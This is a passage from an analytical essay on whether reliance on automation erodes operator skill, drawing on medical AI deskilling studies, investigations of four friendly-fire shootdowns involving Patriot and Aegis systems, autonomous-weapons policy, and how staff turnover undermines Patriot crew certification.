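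In Norway, six experienced doctors found polyps about as often after the AI was removed as before it was introduced, with three improving and three getting worse. The 95% confidence interval for the change in their odds of finding a polyp ran from 24% lower to 12% higher, which is consistent with a moderate loss but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 31% lower odds.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, while the Norwegians were tested after it had been removed, so the effect may disappear once people stop relying on the aid. If so, the Polish case is closer to Patriot, whose operators never have a period without automation.

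However, Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after they began using it. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a "reassuring signal", though doctors may improve over three years for many reasons. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

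Evidence about failure to learn is thinner. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Afterwards, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, they were neither better nor worse than at the start. Some did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the test could have missed a small effect. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained without it, but it compared only six doctors, using past records.

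### How far this applies to missile crews

Endoscopists and pilots get much more practice at the difficult part of their work than Patriot operators do. The Norwegian doctors found a polyp in more than a quarter of their examinations, and laboratory tests can show whether a growth was an adenoma. A pilot who misjudges the airspeed feels the controls shake. A Patriot operator may go through a whole tour without seeing a false missile track, and may not learn whether a doubtful track was a real missile. Skill decay could therefore be a greater danger in air defence than the medical studies suggest.

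The comparison is weaker in other respects. Finding a polyp mostly takes careful looking, whereas spotting a false track means weighing the computer's label against messages, orders and the behaviour of other tracks. The instrument failures the pilots faced are more like that task, but Casner and colleagues tested only 16 people. The finding that pilots keep their manual skills also gives limited reassurance, because a Patriot crew has little manual work to begin with.

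Patriot operators differ most from Casner's pilots and the Polish doctors in what they knew before they came to rely on automation. The pilots had thousands of hours of experience and the doctors had decades, whereas many Patriot operators are still new to the job. Casner and colleagues warn that their encouraging result about manual skills depends on pilots having first mastered those skills, and might not hold if airlines cut back on early training. The Norwegian finding for experienced doctors has the same limit. Veteran warrant officers may well keep most of their judgment through a quiet year on watch, but a new lieutenant who spends that year watching correct labels may never develop it. Tests for skill loss would not reveal this problem, because there would be no earlier skill to compare with.

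## What investigations of mistaken shootdowns found about crew experience

On a quiet watch, it is hard to tell an operator who never learned to question the system from one who has lost the habit. Skill should matter most when a crew must decide whether an aircraft is a threat. Investigators closely examined four cases in which American crews got that decision wrong, two involving Patriot batteries in 2003 and the others involving the warships USS *Vincennes* in 1988 and USS *Gettysburg* in 2024. The investigators published a good deal about training but much less about how long the people on shift had been doing the job.

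### The British Tornado, March 2003

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed both crew members. The aircraft was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent to an air base in Kuwait. The RAF held a board of inquiry, which shared evidence with the US Army's investigators. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board's findings.

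The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The software's criteria for such missiles covered models from all over the world, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, but got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

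The board's summary does not give the crew's ranks or how long they had been in post or served together. The board called them "fully trained", but said their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on the threats Iraq posed or on recognising false alarms. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

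The Register (2004) quoted a harsher description of "inexperienced US troops" who relied heavily on technology and lacked important equipment. The Ministry of Defence's summary does not use that phrase, so the quotation is weak evidence about these soldiers.

The board listed firing doctrine and training together as one of eight contributory factors. It also blamed the criteria for classifying a target as a missile, which were too broad, and rules of engagement that were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft classified as a missile. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that did not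 show in the cockpit. The remaining factors were flight routes planned without regard to the Patriot batteries and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament in a written statement that "no single cause was to blame".

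### The US Navy F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire immediately, even in automatic mode. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a second look before any engagement.

Ten days later, on 2 April, that safeguard failed. A Navy F/A-18 was flying over south-central Iraq when the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software and military accidents in the Texas National Security Review, explains that Patriot radars could produce such tracks when they worked close together and followed the same aircraft.

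The tactical director at battalion told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. In Hawley's account, the director wanted only to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. A launcher fired as soon as it became available, and the missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of an F/A-18. Hawley believes the missile's seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none and locked on to the F/A-18.

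*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives more detail. Riggs, a Texas television journalist, had travelled with the battalion before the shootdown, but his account of the night itself relies on unnamed sources. They told him that the track looked more convincing than any earlier false one. The display indicated that several batteries were tracking a missile from Iraq and that it would land on Echo Battery, the unit that fired. An operator could have checked the track's flight data to see whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the battery fired before anyone did.

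The sources don't identify the people on shift during the shootdown. Before the invasion, Riggs had met one Echo Battery crew, a lieutenant and a specialist, the same combination that researchers later saw in Patriot cabins, but neither took part in the shootdown. The brigade commander had told him that Echo was "a great battery" and that everyone wanted it. A unit with a good reputation can still have inexperienced crews, but her praise is slight evidence that Echo was not unusually weak.

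Longer service on Patriot might not have prepared the crew for this fault. Commanders and soldiers told Riggs that they had never seen anything like the false missiles until they reached Kuwait, and the contractor's trainer could not reproduce them. According to an internal Army briefing that Riggs cites, a battery in Jordan had the same trouble before the invasion, but nobody told the units in Kuwait that supported the Marines. A veteran might still have been quicker to check the track's speed, and more likely to remember what happens when a launcher in automatic mode returns to ready.

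The official findings on the crew's conduct conflict. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a military investigation found that two batteries had mistaken the aircraft for a missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The summary gave no details, although the military had taken more than 20 months to release it (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). An Army board, which wanted the tactical director reprimanded, thought there was enough evidence to stop the engagement even after the launch. Hawley considers the board's judgment hindsight and maintains that the crews in both shootdowns did what they had been trained to do. Crews could have violated the written procedure and still followed their training if they routinely practised something different.

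Better records might have settled the matter, but Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working.

### What the 2003 inquiries concluded about Patriot crews

Hawley and Mares count 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the invasion, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, including one in which an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after its radar had locked on to his aircraft. The battery did not fire at him, so two in 11 is the better figure for crews' decisions to fire.

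The Army's board of inquiry was the bluntest, calling Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard" and criticising training before deployment for emphasising "rote drills" over high-level judgment. The board's report is known mainly through Hawley's team, which quotes these remarks in several publications. Because the remarks concern the standard of training, a crew could have met that standard in full, as the British board thought the crew had, and still have been unready.

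The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, offers a separate view. Its task force finished work in June 2004, about four months before Hawley's team reported to the Army, so it did not simply repeat that team's conclusions. It identified three shortfalls:

- The encrypted form of IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises.
- The air defence systems of the different services shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone".
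- Patriot's largely automatic way of operating, and training that taught operators to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but not a war with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile engaged.

The task force called for more operator involvement, supported by changes to software, displays and training. Its published summary contains no finding on how long operators had served, and the full report is classified. It heard more than 30 briefings, of which one had "training" in its title and none mentioned personnel or staffing. Most of its members came from defence research and engineering organisations, which may explain why they concentrated on equipment.

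Major General Vane had read the earlier inquiries, become convinced that human performance was part of the problem, and asked Hawley's team to assess it. In the Armed Forces Journal, Hawley summarises the findings under two headings. "Undisciplined automation" means that designers automated every function they could and left operators with whatever remained. "Automation misuse" means that crews trusted the system without good reason. The team tried not to put too much blame on the crews, and traced their mistakes to earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders.

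The link between the shootdowns and short tours comes from this team. It observed frequent personnel changes in Patriot units during its 2004 assessment, a year after the war, so the observation doesn't describe the crews on shift in March and April 2003. The Army board, the Defense Science Board and the British board all support the claim that crews had learned to trust the system and had too little practice at questioning it. Their published findings don't establish whether the crews would have done better with another year at the console.

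### USS Vincennes, July 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was in the Strait of Hormuz, inside Iranian waters, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The crew decided to fire about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

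*Machine Failing* summarises the official investigation, which found that the ship's Aegis system supplied accurate data showing that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner leaving an airport would. But crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

Researchers have offered several explanations for the mistake. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times. An engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued strongly for such an indicator in the 1970s but was unsuccessful. The crew may also have mistaken the aircraft's decreasing distance for a loss of altitude.

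A third explanation involves track numbers, the labels crews use for objects on the display. Aegis may have given the airliner a new number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A crew member who asked about the old number would then have heard about the Navy aircraft, which really was descending.

The men in the ship's combat information centre had limited experience of managing Aegis under stress. One tactical officer, according to a *Newsweek* investigation, was uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on his screen. According to *Machine Failing*, the 153-page official report refers to the operators' level of experience nearly 20 times and to the captain more than 70 times, but never to RCA, which designed Aegis. These counts show that the Navy's investigators looked closely at the crew and hardly at the designers, but not how much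 weight they gave to inexperience. The Navy's investigation and later congressional hearings identified human error, including the effects of stress, as the main cause.

Investigators suggested that the crew expected an attack and unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit that expectation, which they called "scenario fulfilment". Later studies placed more emphasis on information overload and awkward displays. *Machine Failing* argues that even the best-trained and most experienced crew could have struggled with the data. That is plausible, but no one tested an experienced crew on the same display under the same pressure.

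Practice before the deployment may not have helped much either. Three weeks after the shootdown, Congress's audit office reported that crews in Aegis tests could work out the general direction, timing and type of the coming threat. One clue was that other aircraft left the area when a test was about to begin. Crews that did well in such tests showed routine expertise but had little chance to show adaptive expertise.

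The Navy responded with a long research programme on team decisions, which Hawley and Mares later drew on for Patriot. They report that one of its conclusions was that training for Aegis operators must go beyond routine drills and develop their ability to adapt to ambiguous situations. The Navy evidently believed that better-prepared crews would make fewer such mistakes, which could be true even if poor preparation was not the main cause of a particular accident.

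### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Investigators had the most to say about practice in the most recent case. Just before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

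The crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had launched drones and missiles at the strike group that night. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the two jets appeared as "unknown" on the ship, and observers there believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The equipment that should have corrected the mistake was faulty. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's finding that the ship had repeatedly lost Link 16, the data link that lets ships and aircraft share positions. The ship's IFF had also failed in several ways over the preceding weeks. The watchstanders, the people on duty at the consoles, did not know that IFF was not working that night.

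The captain decided to fire. Investigators found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. The Navy removed the names of those responsible from the report it released in December 2025. Press accounts of the report don't give the watchstanders' length of service.

The investigators found that the *Gettysburg* had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, although it was in charge of the group's air defence. It had rejoined the group in the Red Sea on 18 December. If the days after that count towards the seven, it had spent only three or four days with the group in the six weeks before it rejoined. That is a long retention interval for skills that depend on knowing how the carrier's aircraft return, whom to call and what normal traffic looks like. Over the whole deployment, the two ships spent nearly 60% of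 their time at sea apart. A strike group official told investigators that their joint training at sea had lasted only two days, which left no time to find out what did not work and try something else.

The investigators also cited "deficient unit and force watchstander proficiency". This is the plainest official criticism of operators' skill in any of the four cases, but it is not a finding that they were inexperienced. A petty officer with eight years at sea can be more out of practice than a newcomer who has just finished an intensive course. The captain's case illustrates the difference between experience and proficiency, since officers usually command a cruiser only after about two decades in the Navy.

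There were many other causes. The ship took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. Link 16 was down for about three hours in the evening. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the crew expected, and commanders switched strike aircraft to air defence, which surprised the captain. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the launches. A radar aircraft overhead also had problems. Calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored.

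A Navy officer told reporters that the fault affecting IFF was "across the board", extending beyond the *Gettysburg* and other cruisers. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the strike group's equipment and proficiency.

The Navy's short public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), is narrower. It lists little integrated training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (crew members speaking up to correct a mistake). It omits the equipment, so anyone who read only the summary would think the shootdown was almost entirely due to human failure.

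### Separating inexperience from the other causes

The table sets out the main candidates in each case.

| Case | Equipment and displays | Command decisions and pressure | Findings about the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Broad missile criteria, faulty IFF, missing codes and communications gear | Doctrine of firing early, battery operating alone | Fully trained, but not on false alarms |
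| F/A-18, 2003 | False ballistic missile track | Order to ready launchers in automatic mode, fear of missile attack | Broke launch procedures, according to one investigation |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | No sign of climb or descent on the display, possible track number mix-up | Confrontation with Iranian speedboats | Misread correct data, little experience of Aegis under stress |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Faulty IFF and Link 16 | Long separation from the group, attack under way | Deficient proficiency, little practice with the group |

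Investigators can separate the causes of a shootdown by asking whether the aircraft would have survived if one condition had been different. The British board did this for the Tornado when it concluded that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented both the mislabelling and the engagement. The aircraft would probably also have survived if the crew had held fire a little longer. But crews had learned to shoot early, and operators with more experience under that doctrine might have fired just as fast, so different training would have helped more reliably than longer service.

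Lack of expertise is a more plausible explanation in the F/A-18 case, because the fatal order depended on a misunderstanding of how standby and automatic mode interact. But the order came from battalion level, where the Army usually places people who know the system better than a battery lieutenant. If Hawley's account is right, the decisive mistake does not fit the common picture of a novice at the console.

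On the *Vincennes*, the correct altitude was available, so a more skilled operator might have read it properly. The indicator that RCA's engineer wanted could have had the same effect without years of training. On the *Gettysburg*, the IFF was broken. Working IFF would have identified the jets, but even without it, a team that had practised with the carrier might have noticed that returning aircraft were missing from the picture.

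*Machine Failing* argues that software design explains such accidents better than the crew does. Contractors built Aegis and Patriot in a fixed sequence of stages and heard from operators only near the end, when changing the design was expensive. Military boards of inquiry rarely examine that history, partly because the officers who staff them want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. The Tornado case is good evidence for this, because exercises had shown poor IFF performance for years. But every American Patriot battery in Iraq used much the same design, and most did not shoot down a friendly aircraft. Design can explain why crews faced so many false threats, but it cannot by itself explain why only some of them fired.

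Command pressure is similarly limited as an explanation. Battle was under way or expected in all four cases, and in Iraq, fear of a chemical attack made hesitation seem dangerous. But The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Navy officials insisted the *Gettysburg* shootdown was preventable despite the tempo of operations.

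Simple arithmetic shows how the causes combine. The expected number of mistaken shootdowns is:

E = N × m × f

- N is the number of times the system observes a friendly aircraft.
- m is the chance that an observation produces a false threat.
- f is the chance that the crew fires at a false threat.

Better equipment mainly lowers m, and better crews lower f. Halving either one halves the expected number of shootdowns. The question of whether the equipment or the crew caused a shootdown therefore has no single answer, because a shootdown requires both m and f to be above zero.

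The Defense Science Board estimated that N was in the millions in 2003, with 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 batteries. If it was two million, two shootdowns could mean that the system produced 200 false threats and crews fired at 1% of them, a good record, or that it produced four and crews fired at half, a terrible one. Riggs writes of hundreds of false tracks, which suggests the first, but he does not give a count or say how many involved friendly aircraft.

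### The crews that held fire

Investigations begin only after a crew has shot down an aircraft, so they cannot show how often similar crews saw a similar display and held fire. Riggs describes three occasions when crews held fire, and these give mixed support to the idea that experience explains why some crews fire and others do not.

Before the invasion, soldiers in the battalion's operations centre in Kuwait were concentrating on an apparent Iraqi missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. The expert knowledge that prevented the shootdown came from outside the crew.

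On the night Lieutenant White died, the system also labelled the other F/A-18 in his flight as a ballistic missile. Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, had orders to launch, but its officers waited, examined the flight data and held fire. Alpha and Echo belonged to the same battalion and faced similar false labels, so this is the closest to a controlled comparison in the 2003 evidence. However, Alpha was further back and had more time. Riggs gives no details of either crew's experience, so it is unclear whether one was more experienced than the other.

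The next day, Echo Battery's radar displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the battery had no contact with battalion. According to his sources, the battery had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. They had gained only one day of service since the shootdown, but they now knew the system could be badly wrong. Other explanations are possible. Fifteen simultaneous missiles would have looked implausible to anyone, and the Air Force's takeover of engagement authority after the shootdown may also have made it easier to hold back.

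Even complete service records for the crews that fired would not prove much about the effect of experience. If 55% of operators in 2003 had six months or less in post, as in the later Fort Bragg sample, and experience made no difference, there would still have been a 30% chance that two operators picked at random, one from each shootdown, were both newcomers. The fact that both shootdowns came from American batteries is similarly weak evidence that allied crews were better prepared. The United States supplied up to 40 of the 62 batteries, so the chance that two batteries picked at random would both be American was up to about 41%.

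To estimate the effect of experience, researchers would need records of false threats, including those that crews did not fire on. For each one, they would need to know how much time the crew had, what state the equipment was in, how long each person on shift had been in post and how long they had worked together. They could then compare crews that saw similar displays. The 2003 Patriot data include only two shootdowns, so any estimate from them would be very uncertain even if every recorder had worked.

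The Navy is in a better position to compare crews. More than 30 of its surface warships took part in the recent fighting, and Houthi forces tried to attack its ships and aircraft more than 200 times. The IFF fault extended well beyond the *Gettysburg*, so some crews probably had the same bad information and correctly held fire. If their combat systems kept recordings, investigators could compare those crews' recent practice with that of the *Gettysburg*, which had spent seven of 45 days with its group.

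## What a certificate shows about a crew, and how staffing weakens it

The American crews in these four cases were presumably all cleared for duty, and the British board called the crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained". Armed forces clear people largely by certifying them. But a certificate shows that particular people were judged qualified on a particular day, while government promises about automated weapons apply to whoever is at the console when a track appears, perhaps months later.

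### What governments require of operators

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Patriot in semi-automatic mode roughly fits the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets an operator has selected. In automatic mode it is closer to what the directive calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. In both modes, the design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the department's news release *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

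The 2012 version of the policy required the heads of the military services to certify that operators had trained in a system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures, so that the operators could exercise appropriate judgment. The service heads also had to review that training periodically. The policy set no minimum hours, pass mark or expiry date.

Before its 2023 revision, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons also did not require a "human in the loop", a phrase that appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy at the time, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Anyone proposing an autonomous weapon had to pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and ships against very fast or very large attacks, which is close to Patriot's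 work against ballistic missiles.

"Appropriate" judgment has no agreed definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that in 2016 the US Mission to the United Nations called the vagueness deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where the weapon operates. A flexible standard is reasonable for a policy covering everything from drones to missile defence, but it gives a battalion commander no way to tell whether a particular crew meets it.

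In 2006 Hawley and colleagues offered definitions that a commander could come closer to testing. They called human oversight meaningful if supervision is "actual and not theoretical or abstract", and human control positive if decisions to shoot or hold fire come from conscious problem solving rather than uncritical acceptance of the computer's recommendation. In 2017 Hawley still described positive human control as undefined, so the Army had apparently not adopted his team's wording.

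British policy is similar to American policy. Since 2022 it has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and it allows that involvement to consist of setting the limits within which a system operates. Its example is a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than a person can react.

The UN talks have produced principles but no treaty. In 2019 the participating governments agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Just Security reports that a draft text was still under discussion in 2025 and that disagreement over definitions had delayed a binding treaty, which the UN wanted by 2026. The convention under which the governments meet is due to hold its next review conference in November 2026.

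The American policy may also be about to change. In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it annually (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline passed by the end of September, apparently without a public announcement of a new version. Human Rights Watch (2023) had called for transparent reviews of autonomous weapons, limited use of waivers and an international treaty.

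Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In response, a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Since 1991, Patriot crews have monitored a machine that initiates the shot, so their record is some guide to how this works in practice.

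None of these policies specifies how long an operator must have served or how recently a crew must have practised together. They leave both to the armed forces, which handle them mainly through certification.

### From "certified" to "judgment was exercised"

Suppose a government argues that a human judged a particular engagement because a certified crew was on shift. That follows only if all of these conditions hold:

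1. The test covered judgment, including cases in which the computer was wrong.
2. The people who passed the test are the people on shift.
3. They still have the skill they showed in the test.
4. The software, the airspace and the enemy's weapons have not changed in ways that make the test out of date.
5. They have enough time and information to reach a different decision from the computer's.

An evaluator can check what the test covers, but the other conditions depend on what happens after the test. If each of the five conditions held on 90% of shifts, independently of the others, all five would hold on only 59% of shifts. Even on those shifts, the crew might accept the computer's label without thinking about it.

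Personnel turbulence weakens a certificate most directly by putting people on shift who were not in the crew that was tested. It also adds to skill decay when former operators return to a crew after a long absence, and it can make the test less strict, because a unit short of crews has a reason to pass marginal ones. It has little effect on the software, the threat or the time available, although a newly arrived crew will know less about the local airspace.

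### What a Patriot crew has to pass

Hawley and Mares describe in detail how the 5th Battalion of the 7th Air Defense Artillery Regiment handles certification. Their account dates from 2007, and other units may certify differently. The battalion groups its tasks into numbered "tables" and scores the difficulty of simulated air battles on a scale.

| Stage | Deadline after joining the unit | Air battle to be fought |
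|---|---|---|
| Basic skills, Tables I–IV | 90 days | Low intensity (level 5) |
| Intermediate skills, Tables V–VIII | 180 days | Medium intensity (level 11) |
| Advanced skills, Tables IX–XII | 270 days | High intensity (level 16) |
| Sustainment training | Rest of the posting | None specified |

Soldiers must pass every task for their own position and show a growing knowledge of tactics. The basic stage certifies individuals. Crew training begins at Table V, and Table VIII is the entry-level standard for a Patriot crew.

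Even the individual certificate may overstate what a soldier can do. Unit staff told the researchers that graduates of the enlisted specialist course arrived with Table IV certification, but the units' trainers generally did not think they met that standard. They said the same about new lieutenants. Hawley and Mares did not say whether the trainers were right, but recommended that newcomers repeat the basic material before joining crew training, especially if more than a month had passed since the course.

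Interviewees in the team's assessment of the 2003 shootdowns often remarked that Table VIII certification "really amounts to a 'learners permit'". Hawley and Mares agree, and call a crew at this level a novice, able to handle situations that are as they appear but likely to struggle with ambiguous ones. They also identify Table VIII as the "limited standard" that the Army's board of inquiry criticised after the shootdowns. They don't say how many interviewees made the "learners permit" remark, so it is better evidence of a common opinion among experts than of how crews performed.

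A learner drives with a qualified driver in the next seat. The Patriot equivalent would be a veteran in the cabin with a newly certified crew, but Graves and colleagues found lieutenants and junior soldiers in the crew posts. More experienced supervisors usually oversaw them from the battalion's own cabin, over a voice or data link.

Higher certification may not test judgment either. The battalion describes its certification stages by how intense the battle is, but an intense battle can consist of many tracks that the computer has labelled correctly. In the simulated battles that Graves and colleagues watched, a situation requiring a decision beyond prioritising tasks came up about once every two battles. If these situations occur at random, about 61% of battles contain none, and a crew tested on three battles has a 22% chance of never facing one.

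Evaluators can avoid this by writing such situations into the script, but Hawley and Mares estimate that after about three uses with the same group, trainees recognise a scenario and adjust their behaviour to it. Turnover helps slightly, because newcomers have not seen the old scenarios.

#### The test unit of 2005 and 2006

One unit completed its training without becoming competent. The Army had developed a new version of Patriot's software, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the faults that emerged in Iraq. The Army planned to test it with ordinary soldiers before releasing it more widely, and the unit chosen for the test trained on the software from autumn 2005 to summer 2006.

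Hawley and Mares were on the team that evaluated the human side of the trial. They report that the unit completed its training events but did not meet its individual or crew performance objectives. Neither the instruction on the new equipment nor the unit's own follow-on training solved the problem.

They give no scores, so it is unclear how far short the unit fell. The test unit also had to learn new software, which a normal unit would not have to do every year. Still, anyone checking only whether the scheduled training had taken place would have judged this unit ready. The unit also had most of a year to prepare, and it knew outsiders would watch the test.

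### Pressure to certify quickly

A battery without two certified crews does not count as ready, so a commander who fails a marginal crew may make the battery unready. Hawley and Mares accept that the 180- and 270-day deadlines may be "a practical necessity for unit status reporting purposes", but warn commanders not to equate certification with qualification.

Hawley believes that before the 2003 war, commanders focused training on getting crews certified to join the unit's operational rotation and did too little to develop their skills. In his account, completing drills correctly became the measure of readiness.

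Some of the pressure to certify weak crews is legitimate. If a battery on continuous duty has two certified crews and fails a third, the first two must work 12-hour shifts. The commander has to weigh the risk of putting a weak crew on duty against the risk of exhausting two better ones, and failing the weak crew is not always the right choice.

Short tours make this harder. A soldier who takes all the time allowed reaches Table VIII six months into a 24-month tour and Table XII after nine months. Under the same rules, a soldier on a 12-month tour in South Korea would have only three months left after completing Table XII before the unit had to start again with a replacement. Hawley and colleagues named training time and job progression as one of three obstacles to developing adaptive crews, along with the quality of training and soldiers' motivation.

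A unit that needs crews quickly may also mark them generously. Hawley and Mares recommended independent-minded quality checks on scenarios, instructors and evaluations, and their advice on marking was "No rubber rulers!" They cite no case of a crew passing unfairly, so this is only a warning about an incentive.

### How long a certified crew stays intact

To pass Table VIII, soldiers must be able to fight "as part of a designated crew". If the lieutenant is then replaced, nobody has tested the new crew together, although the other two members have passed. An Army rule could require the new crew to repeat the full certification, pass a shorter check, or only practise together.

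Hawley and Mares mention no such rule in their account of the battalion's programme, and they give no expiry date for certificates. After Table XII, the programme consists of reading, tactical seminars and periodic refresher training for as long as the soldier stays in the unit. The effect of different rules on crews therefore has to be calculated.

Suppose each member of a crew serves a fixed tour of T months and arrivals are evenly spread. On the day of the test, each person is equally likely to be at any point in the tour, so the chance that a given member will still be there t months later is 1 − t/T. For n members whose departures are independent, the chance that nobody has left is:

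P = (1 − t/T)ⁿ

If a crew's three members serve 18-month tours and the crew was tested six months ago, the probability P that all three tested members are still in it is (1 − 6/18)³, or about 30%. The table gives P for other tour lengths.

| Tour | Intact after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 42% | 13% | 0% |
| 18 months | 58% | 30% | 4% |
| 24 months | 67% | 42% | 13% |
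| 36 months | 77% | 58% | 30% |

The communications operator is not an air defender, so a commander might care only about whether the officer and the assistant are still in the crew. With 18-month tours, the chance that both remain six months after certification is 44%.

More frequent certification raises the share of crews that still have every member who was tested. For crews on 18-month tours, that share averages 37% with annual certification, 60% with certification every six months and 78% with quarterly certification. But each test takes time away from training, and frequent tests give crews more chances to learn the test scenarios.

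If a battery certifies three crews and nobody retests them, the chance that departures will leave at least two intact six months later is only about 21%. A rule that cancels the certificate whenever a member changes would therefore leave most batteries short of certified crews unless they tested almost continuously. This gives the Army a strong reason to prefer a looser rule.

The formula probably overestimates the chance that a randomly formed crew stays together, because it includes people who have just arrived and cannot yet have certified. If operators spend their first six months qualifying, those who are certified have at most 12 months left of an 18-month tour. The chance that three certified operators are all still there after six months is then 12.5%.

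A commander can do much better by forming a crew from three people who have just qualified. Barring illness or reassignment, all three will still be there six months later, but they will all leave in the same month. The calculation leaves out swaps between crews to cover leave and courses, which would lower every figure in the table.

A crew that changes members might perform as well as before if the replacements are well trained. Hawley and Mares cite Army research by Grubb and colleagues (1995), who found that training helicopter and other aircrews in coordination worked as well as keeping the same people together. Turnover more certainly weakens the certificate, because no evaluator has seen what the new crew can do.

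### What else changes after the test

A certificate shows when a crew passed its test, but each skill begins to fade after the crew last practises it. The battalion's programme describes air battle skills as "highly perishable". A crew that certified in January and has stood watch every day since may not have practised questioning a false missile track in that time.

New software can make a certificate outdated even if the crew has forgotten nothing. Post-Deployment Build 6 was supposed to make Patriot safer, but crews still had to learn what it did differently. An operator who remembers how the old version mislabelled tracks may distrust labels that the new one gets right.

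The threat can also change. The crew that shot down the Tornado had trained on generic threats rather than Iraq's weapons. Other crews were misled by false ballistic missiles, which were new to the units in Kuwait and which a test at the home station could hardly have included.

Hawley credits the Army with improving its training after 2003. It added incidents like the shootdowns to its scenarios and taught trainees how to query the system to check a track's classification, so later certificates should cover more of what went wrong in Iraq. But he reports that training had not become substantially longer by 2017.

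Better staffing cannot make up for missing information. In the Tornado case, a veteran crew would have had the same incomplete air picture and the same minute or so to decide, though it might have been more suspicious of the label.

### Whether a weak crew leaves the machine in charge

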